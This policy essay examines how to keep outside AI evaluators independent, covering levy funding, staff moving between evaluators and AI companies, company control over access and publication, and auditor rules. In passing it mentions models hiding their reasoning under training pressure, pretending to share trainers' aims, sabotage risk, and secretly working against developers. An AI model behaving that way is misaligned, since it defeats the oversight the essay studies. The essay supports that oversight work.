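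Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend a compulsory levy instead. One body would license evaluators and review their work. A separately governed administrator would collect the levy and assign evaluators through a committee whose members serve fixed terms. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would have a vote.

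Evaluators would bid for work by submitting test plans. The administrator would check their skill and security before comparing prices, then rotate the work among qualified evaluators or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more faults.

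The plan would also set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These tests are the closest equivalent to the engineers' checks in Gujarat. Without them, an assigned evaluator could do careless work and still collect its fee.

Existing levies provide only partial models. American public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. The agency examines the evidence itself and decides whether a drug may be sold, whereas Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators supply evidence and leave decisions to regulators and courts.

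A levy would give its administrator a great deal of power. If the levy became almost the only source of income for evaluators, they would have reason to please the administrator, whose views about which risks mattered could shape the whole field. Companies might try to influence appointments to the administrator's committee, or persuade legislators to keep the levy too low. Linking the levy to capital spending would also increase the administrator's budget as the industry grew. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the administrator published its reasons for each assignment and had outsiders audit its accounts.

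The shortage of evaluators is a more immediate problem. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many certified firms could do roughly the same job, and more of them volunteered than the trial needed. If only two teams can test a model for a particular danger and one has a conflict, the administrator can only assign the other. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the levy on training, shared methods and new entrants, but that would take time. Evaluators would still need rules on their consulting work and their staff's shares.

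Governments could instead pay for evaluations from taxes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded evaluation institutes with legal protection from the interests of the companies they test and budgets large enough to attract leading experts. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider government contractors and grants to outside organisations, which would give officials access to skills they lack.

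State funding removes the need to please a paying company, but a government could still cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it. Pay is also a difficulty. Berger told Semafor that the American and British institutes had struggled to keep staff. Mixed funding could reduce reliance on any one source. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and uses separate committees to oversee and review its research.

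An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer itself must "retain" the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Legislators could keep the yearly audit but have a state body choose and pay the auditor, with developers covering the cost.

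## Staff who move between evaluators and AI companies

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it hires people who used to work for them, and its researchers may later leave for jobs at those companies. A bar on building or investing would not stop these moves. An evaluator with no second job and no shares can still have a reason to go easy on a company, or to be hard on it.

Evaluators who used to work at an AI company may feel loyal to it or resent it, and they may still own its shares. Those who hope to work at one may avoid annoying it, or may try to impress it by finding faults that others missed. Friendships and shared offices can make criticism awkward even if nobody changes jobs. Staff who move can also spread know-how. A researcher who joins a developer may know an evaluator's private tests or a competitor's internal methods, and will still remember them after signing a confidentiality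 agreement.

### Evaluators with past or future jobs at the companies they test

During METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in its description of its methods. Bak-Coleman points out that METR could still answer "No" to AEF-1's question about whether anyone on the evaluation also worked for the company, because the question doesn't cover job talks.

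The talks matter more because the assessment depended heavily on judgement. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An evaluator who wanted the job could have favoured one interpretation without misreporting any fact. Readers could not check for this because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess, because a finding of rapid acceleration might please Anthropic's investors but alarm officials.

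Other cases involve past work. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI for METR in 2025. METR credited him with work on evaluations and infrastructure in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The move was public, but METR did not mention it in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Wired reported that when Cunningham left OpenAI, he warned colleagues of a tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. Readers might therefore suspect him of bias against OpenAI as readily as bias in its favor.

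Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI listed Hewitt as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. A consultant who later evaluates the same model may be checking work they helped with. The overlap seems small in this case, since persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but Bak-Coleman argues that ordinary academic rules would have required disclosure of ties like these.

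METR came closer to reviewing its own work in 2025, when it examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR disclosed in a footnote to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that a few of its staff had earlier given informal feedback on drafts, as individuals. People who helped improve an argument may find it more convincing than a stranger would.

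METR nevertheless challenged Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's final review accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but listed three significant disagreements. A reviewer with no connection to Anthropic might have reached the same verdict, but confirming that would have required a second review.

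METR's founder, Beth Barnes, kept shares in OpenAI after leaving a job there. Barnes later sold them all "to minimize real or perceived" conflict with METR's work. The sale took longer than Barnes wanted because OpenAI, a private company, gave shareholders few chances to sell. It also refused to let Barnes donate the shares or give them to another employee. In 2021, Barnes had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, which reduced what Barnes would gain if the shares rose in value but did not end the conflict.

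New staff might be unable to obey a rule that required them to sell their shares in an AI company at once. An evaluator could instead keep them off work involving that company and its competitors until they could sell.

Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when leaving the company. OpenAI later said by email that it would release Barnes from that clause, but it was unclear whether an email was legally sufficient. Barnes did not recall worrying about a financial penalty, but thought signing had probably had some effect, because an evaluator needs a reputation for keeping agreements before companies will trust it with secrets. Any company that gives an evaluator access should release its own former employees from such clauses in writing.

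Barnes considered other pressures more important. Confidentiality agreements stop people from using what they saw inside a company, and a company can punish critics informally, such as by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their colleagues. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. An evaluator who has never worked for an AI company can feel all of these pressures.

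### Friends and shared offices

METR discloses that its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and names their shared workplace as Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic may hear sooner about a problem worth investigating, but the friends may also absorb each other's assumptions about which risks are serious. Shares are easier to deal with than friendships, because a researcher can sell them and say exactly what they were worth.

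METR disclosed these ties, as its policy requires for conflicts it cannot remove. Requiring recusal for friendships would be difficult in a small field, since it could exclude most of the people who understand the work. A narrower rule could require recusal for ties to spouses, partners, housemates and close relatives, and only disclosure for ties to acquaintances. Gyges bases the comparison with accountants on these closer relationships.

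Embedding evaluators in AI companies necessarily creates new ties between them. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot at OpenAI with broader access in 2027, and Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have had trouble staying independent. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision of banks, and his 2009 report criticised supervisors for deferring too much to the banks. Evaluators could reduce this risk by rotating their embedded staff and having colleagues outside the company review drafts, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

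### Appointments at government institutes

Government evaluators recruit from the same small pool. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction. She was the first director of the American institute now called CAISI when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and she left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. This does not show that the institute favoured Anthropic, but a formal waiting period would have made it easier to tell whether it did.

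Paul Christiano has moved in both directions. After working on alignment at OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Bloomberg called Christiano a "US AI adviser" in its headline on the appointment. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, counts Christiano as one of two directors out of 11 who do not also sit on the company's board, which makes the seat less commercial than most. Still, American law generally bars federal officials from decisions that affect the finances of an organisation whose board they sit on, so anyone holding both roles would have to stay out of CAISI's tests of OpenAI.

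The appointment also creates a conflict of interest for METR. Christiano's spouse helped lead METR's Hugging Face investigation. METR says that investigation ended before the appointment, but in November OpenAI announced plans for two more assessments with METR. Recusing the spouse from both would deal with the conflict with little disruption, because it involves one person and one company.

### Whether job prospects make examiners lenient

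No researcher has measured whether AI evaluators soften their findings before joining a company. Research on other examiners suggests that whether they do depends on who is likely to hire them.

Credit-rating analysts sometimes take jobs at companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared those analysts' ratings with the ratings that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers too generously, but not the other companies they covered. The prospect of a job therefore explains the generous ratings better than general leniency does.

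American patent examiners often leave to join firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) similarly found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have hoped to join. If AI evaluators behave the same way, a rule that covers only actual job offers would miss leniency toward companies they merely hope to join.

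But job prospects can also make examiners stricter. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 cases of misleading accounts. Those who later joined private law firms generally had stronger results, whereas weaker results would be expected if they had gone easy on companies to please future employers. Winning difficult cases is a good way for lawyers to show law firms their ability. There were some signs of leniency in a smaller group of lawyers, based in Washington.

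Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found that analysts who left a rating agency for investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. This advantage disappeared for securities sold by the bank that later hired them. The prospect of a job in the industry seems to have encouraged good work overall, but also easier treatment of the future employer.

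AI evaluators have reason to build a reputation for skill, because frontier AI companies employ their own teams to find faults in models and would probably prefer to hire someone who finds real ones. Embedded evaluators can show this skill directly to the company's researchers, even if the public never sees evidence of it. But the SEC's lawyers mostly went to law firms rather than to the companies they had pursued, while AI evaluators' most likely employers include the few companies whose models they test. The evidence on rating analysts and patent examiners is therefore more relevant than the SEC evidence, particularly once an evaluator has begun talking to one company about a job.

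Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* that more American bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks were paying for expertise rather than rewarding leniency. They identified a subtler incentive for regulators, who could gain from complicated rules that only insiders understand. AI evaluators might likewise benefit from methods so elaborate that companies had to hire them to interpret the results.

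Movement can also weaken examinations carried out after the employee has left. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an executive or director. Such a person may know how the auditors work and still have friends among them. Other researchers have found no such pattern, so the evidence is mixed. Still, a former AI evaluator could tell a developer which behaviours a test checks for and which it tends to miss. Changing the tests after a senior evaluator leaves would help more than questioning that person's motives.

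### Remedies and the shortage of evaluators

The research supports a strict rule for job talks. An evaluator could require staff to report serious talks with a company and stay off any assessment of it until the talks end. Apollo Research's recusal rule concerns financial interests, so it might cover a job offer that included shares but probably not an early conversation. Staff may keep quiet, though, especially if their current employer would be unhappy that they were looking elsewhere. A promise not to penalise them for reporting talks would make the rule easier to follow.

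Recusal is difficult for a small organisation. METR names 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership, and only some of them will know how to judge a particular training method. Barnes once wrote that METR lacked the capacity to promise thorough evaluations to every leading company at short notice. If the only qualified person has a conflict of interest, METR could let that person explain the evidence and have someone without the conflict draw the conclusions.

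A cooling-off period prevents someone from changing roles for a set time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocol for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has the right to screen Transluce's embedded staff, which may protect OpenAI's secrets from people with ties to competitors, but the company has less reason to reject someone who is biased in its favor.

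The effect of a cooling-off period depends on which moves it covers. If it applied to people leaving an AI company, it would have kept Cunningham off evaluations of OpenAI for a time, but METR could still have used Cunningham's skills on other work. Requiring people to wait after leaving an evaluator weakens the temptation to please a future employer, because the reward comes later and is less certain. American law already makes senior auditors wait a year before taking certain financial posts at a client.

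A waiting period could restrict evaluators much more than accountants, who have thousands of possible employers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If its staff had to wait before joining any company that METR had tested, they would be shut out of most of the frontier industry. Good researchers might then go straight to a developer, where the pay is better. Fewer would be deterred if the wait applied only to people who had worked on a company's assessment, and only to jobs at that company. They could still take what they had learned to a competitor, so confidentiality agreements would have to cover that risk.

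A waiting period would also be hard to enforce through employment contracts in California, where METR is based, because state law generally voids contracts that stop employees from joining another employer. An AI company could promise not to hire the evaluators who had assessed it, but agreements between employers not to recruit each other's staff can raise antitrust problems. A law written for evaluators would be a firmer basis for a waiting period.

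Strict limits on hiring former AI company employees would do more harm than having them disclose their earlier jobs. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Much of that knowledge comes from working on frontier models, and an evaluator without it may fail to notice what a company has left out. Disclosure takes almost no effort. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months, a period that would have included Cunningham's time at OpenAI.

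When an analyst leaves an American credit-rating agency for a company the analyst helped to rate, the agency must also check whether the conflict of interest influenced the ratings and correct them if it did. An AI evaluator could similarly ask a colleague without ties to the company to re-examine a departing researcher's recent work. This would not delay anyone's career, but the colleague would need to see the original evidence, much of which may still be inside the company after an embedded assessment.

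## Reliance on the tested company for access, computing power and permission to publish

Re-examining a departed researcher's work requires evidence held by the AI company, as does almost any study of a model before its release. The company decides which models and records evaluators see, how long they have, and how much of the evidence they can publish. Barring evaluators from building frontier models or investing in them would not change this.

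### What an evaluator cannot supply itself

A company's newest models run only on computers it controls, often long before customers can use them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose at this stage, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on what a company's staff do, such as whether their monitoring covers every use of a model and how they respond when it misbehaves. An evaluator needs internal records to study these practices.

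Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much those records can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. The public version described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction it could not have made from the public version alone.

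Most evaluators get much less, typically "black-box" access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they also tend to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under such limits, an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability, or overstate one because it has no time to repeat a surprising result.

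Evaluators also need to run models many thousands of times, and the companies often cover the cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given METR tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, and says that the compensation never depends on the results.

METR could now afford to pay for some of its tokens. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money also has to cover salaries and several ambitious projects. It could still buy a lot of time on released models at ordinary prices, but no company sells time on unreleased ones.

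Some work also needs more computing power than evaluators have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it through further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outside assessors to review these experiments but not to repeat them, because few organisations other than major AI companies had the necessary equipment and skills. The assessors' comments led OpenAI to change its final procedure. But they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the experiments, and nobody independent produced a second result to compare with OpenAI's.

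### How a bar on building would affect this reliance

An evaluator that trained its own frontier models would have a large computing cluster, engineers to run it, and models to try new tests on. It could probably have repeated the gpt-oss experiments. An evaluator that promises never to build frontier models has less reason to own a cluster and would find it harder to pay for one, so it is more likely to borrow computing power from the companies it tests.

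However, owning a frontier model would not give an evaluator access to OpenAI's next one. OpenAI would probably be less willing to give access to a competitor, and Charnock and colleagues note that even evaluators who don't build models may carry know-how from one AI company to another. Barring evaluators from building models therefore makes it harder for them to have their own computing power but may make it easier for them to get access to companies' models.

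Computing power is easier to find elsewhere than access to the model. An evaluator can rent it, although some of the largest providers have their own interest in AI. Google trains frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in companies that do. A provider still has less influence over the evaluator than the tested company does, because it doesn't control the evidence and the evaluator can switch to another provider. A bar should let evaluators own or rent large clusters for testing, and restrict only what they train on them.

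### Illustration: what losing access could cost

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why revocable access could make an evaluator cautious. Suppose that access to one company is worth v a year to the evaluator, and that publishing a critical report raises the chance of losing it for good, from next year on, by q. The evaluator counts access next year as worth d times as much as access this year, access the year after as worth d × d, and so on. All the lost years together are then worth v × d/(1 − d), and the expected cost of publishing is

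q × v × d/(1 − d).

If q is 0.2 and d is 0.9, the lost years are worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 years of access. An extra one-in-five chance of losing them costs the evaluator 1.8 years of access. Guarantees reduce this cost by very different amounts:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected cost, in years of access |
|---|---|---|
| The company can end access for good next year | 0.2 × 0.9/0.1 | 1.8 |
| Access is guaranteed for three more years, then the company can end it | 0.2 × 0.9⁴/0.1 | 1.3 |
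| Access is permanent, but the company can make it half as useful | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 | 0.9 |
| The company can end access, but a regulator restores it after a year | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Access is permanent and the company cannot weaken it | 0 | 0 |

A three-year guarantee of access helps surprisingly little, because the company can wait for it to expire and most of the value of access comes later. A quick way of restoring lost access helps much more. Even with a permanent right to enter the building, an evaluator who criticises the company still stands to lose half as much as with no protection if the company can respond by assigning unhelpful staff or supplying only the records listed in the law.

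The value of q is unknown, and it may be small while evaluators are in the news, because a company that dropped its evaluator after a bad report would attract further attention. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic was preparing in October to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and had devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. Shutting METR out would have undercut that presentation.

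METR has also criticised Anthropic while depending on it for access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that depending on a company does not stop METR from criticising it, but it can't show whether an evaluator with guaranteed access would have put the criticism more strongly.

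Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This is right as a description of METR's legal position, and the calculation shows why it matters even if Anthropic never uses that power. But METR's work can still be useful as a check, because METR can embarrass the company by publishing what it finds or announcing that it has lost access.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

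Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, 2026, gives six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, confidential communications with lawyers and details of how Anthropic designs its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

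Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The narrow list therefore protects METR only if Anthropic interprets the categories narrowly. METR's right to complain publicly gives Anthropic some reason to do so.

OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, gives each of its four assessors a defined subject and bases their access on what that subject requires. METR's first assessment will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will set its own priorities within that run but will not have unrestricted access to the company. Apollo Research will examine whether models might work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

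| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
| What the company can remove | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
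| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees said, or Apollo must establish it another way | No results on internal-only models |

Transluce cautions that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If Transluce reports nothing on a subject, readers will be able to check whether OpenAI had refused it access.

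Transluce also has a better route for disputes than a public complaint. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit foundation's board, or raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. But it cannot replace an outside regulator, because it is part of OpenAI's own structure.

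The OpenAI projects are also short, and the evaluators want more of them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while hoping for the next project, so the threat that matters is that OpenAI might not renew the work. OpenAI could do that without ending an agreement or explaining itself publicly.

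### Critics and companies on the terms

Several safety researchers share Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's September pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots."

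Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI approves in advance certain employees with whom Apollo can talk. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

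Employees may be reluctant to speak freely even where the terms allow it. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. Whether or not OpenAI's accusation was fair, employees who think a conversation could get them fired will be careful about what they tell an evaluator. A company can reasonably insist that confidential material go through agreed channels, because an evaluator that receives it informally may not have promised to protect it. But an agreement could reduce employees' fear by listing what they are free to discuss and protecting those who stay within the list.

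Apollo Research accepts that its access is limited and relies on being open about the limits. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can explain these limits publicly, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "an essential part of this pilot". Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. This protects readers from false confidence, but they still won't know what Apollo would have found with better access.

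Companies have good reasons for some of the restrictions. Evaluators who see inside a model or its safeguards learn things that would help a thief or a competitor, and hackers target evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two attacks earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called the attacks near-misses and increased its spending on security.

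Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can work on the company's premises, use accounts that expire automatically and see only what their task requires, and the company can log what they open. These measures take up the company's staff time, so Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. Security justifies controls on how evaluators handle secrets, but it is a weaker reason for keeping evaluators away from employees, who can explain a problem without handing over a model.

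### Who can check the published findings

Evaluators used to need more permission than they do under the 2026 agreements. In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and to treat results from unreleased models as confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, so a tester could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let METR, Apollo Research and others publish. But a right to approve publications is broader than a right to remove secrets, because a company can use it to delay or stop a whole report.

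Even without a veto, a company can remove so much information that readers have little to check. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. That permission was much broader than the categories announced in October, though the work probably began before then, since METR lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some removals hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

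A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The report had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and Anthropic broadly agreed. Members of Parliament considering how to respond had to rely on METR and Anthropic for that conclusion.

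A second evaluator could settle this without publishing the secrets by reviewing the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and reporting whether it reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's plan to give its committee Transluce's full report would provide part of this check. A legislature could require companies to show the full evidence to a regulator or to a few officials with security clearance, who would not have to please the company to keep their access.

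### Testing released models without permission

Evaluators can avoid asking for access by waiting until a model is on sale or available to download. METR produced three of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026 this way, with no company involvement, and the other 12 in partnership with developers. The three covered freely downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model came from a partnership.

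Testing a downloadable model is about as independent as evaluation can be. The developer cannot end access, read the report in advance or quietly change the model during testing, and another team can repeat the tests on the same version. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Companies that sell access to a model without releasing it keep its weights secret.

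An evaluator testing a model available only as a commercial product still depends on the developer. The product's safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is, and usage limits can prevent the evaluator from running enough trials. The company may also suspend the evaluator's account, because many safety tests look like attempts to do something dangerous. A law could protect good-faith testers from suspension if they registered in advance and followed rules on handling dangerous results.

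Such testing also comes after release, when people may already have misused the model, and it cannot cover what models do inside the company. It is most useful as a check on evaluators with privileged access. If METR reported that a model could not do something and an outsider with an ordinary account showed that it could, readers would learn about METR's reliability as well as the model's abilities.

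### Public computing power

Governments already give researchers time on publicly funded computers, through Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer and the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, to which AI companies have contributed. Reserving part of such a system for evaluators would ease the shortage of computing power that a bar on building models could worsen. Evaluators could use it to run downloadable models at scale, develop tests, and repeat experiments like those on gpt-oss instead of only reviewing them.

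Public computing power would do little for tests of unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI run these models on their own systems and would be reluctant to copy the weights to a shared machine, where they might be stolen. Charnock and colleagues discuss tools that could let evaluators work on a model without seeing its contents, but these are not yet efficient enough to rely on for very large calculations. A government that owns public computers also has some influence over which evaluators get time on them, so an allocation committee would need the same protection from officials that a levy's administrator would need from companies.

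### Access guaranteed by law

A right to access would address the largest cost in the illustration, but lawmakers would have to define what the right includes. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and the code does not say what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

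- Black-box use with minimal information, which might suit a small update to an existing model.
- Partial access to the model's inner workings with substantial information, for a release that is much more capable than the last.
- Full access with comprehensive information, for a leap in capability or when the decision to release depends on the results.

Without such definitions, a company could meet a legal duty by giving evaluators the least useful kind of access. Lawmakers would also need to set a minimum testing period and let evaluators appeal quickly to someone outside the company, since the illustration suggests that restoring access within a year removes most of the pressure.

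Who holds the right of access also matters. The Illinois law that requires yearly audits from 2028 guarantees that some auditor will get access, but the developer can choose a different one after a harsh report, so each auditor could still lose the work. The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it on their behalf. These experts don't need to stay on good terms with the developer, although they may want another appointment from the Commission.

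Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would make it more important to decide who can be an evaluator. At present, a company can refuse to admit a competitor. If the law took away that choice, companies would have a strong case that nobody with a right to see their secrets should build a rival model or own part of a company that does.

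## Existing rules that keep testers apart from makers

Any law that gave evaluators a right of access would have to define who qualifies. Lawmakers could borrow from the rules for accountants, safety inspectors and product certifiers, who also see confidential information about the businesses they check. Most of these rules are narrower than TSMC's voluntary promise, because they stop examiners from working for or investing in a client but allow them to work for or invest in the client's competitors.

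### Financial auditors

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act forbids an accounting firm to sell certain other services to a listed company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems, and management. The client's audit committee must approve any other service, such as tax advice, in advance.

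The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's list of services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit mainly keeps them from checking their own work. Designing an accounting system is the item most like building an AI model, and an auditor may still design one for any company it doesn't audit. If lawmakers copied the act for AI, an evaluator of OpenAI's models could not help train them, but it could train a competing model for Google or for itself.

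The rules on auditors' investments also cover the client but not its competitors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) restricts financial, employment and business relationships between an accountant and an audit client. Under *ET Section 100*, a standard of the PCAOB, the board that supervises auditors, people connected with an audit may not hold "any direct or material indirect financial interest in the client". An accountant could therefore audit Ford while investing in General Motors. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators also don't rule out investments in competitors of the company being evaluated.

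The PCAOB standard also covers some shares that an auditor holds in trust for others. An auditor who is a trustee counts as conflicted if the trust owns shares in the client and the auditor can make the trust's investment decisions, or if the trust owns more than 10% of the client. A similar rule for AI would apply to an evaluator who helped run a foundation with a large block of Anthropic shares, even if the evaluator owned none.

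Accenture would probably fail the restriction on business relationships. In the 1990s the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft, a software company, while its consultants earned large sums installing PeopleSoft's products for other businesses. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that this relationship broke the independence rules, ordered Ernst & Young to give up about $1.7 million in audit fees, and barred it from taking on new listed clients for six months. The SEC had not accused the firm of getting PeopleSoft's accounts wrong. Accenture's work helping companies adopt Claude closely resembles what Ernst & Young was doing.

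Under Sarbanes-Oxley's cooling-off rule, an accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The auditor can still take the job, but doing so disqualifies the firm, which gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go.

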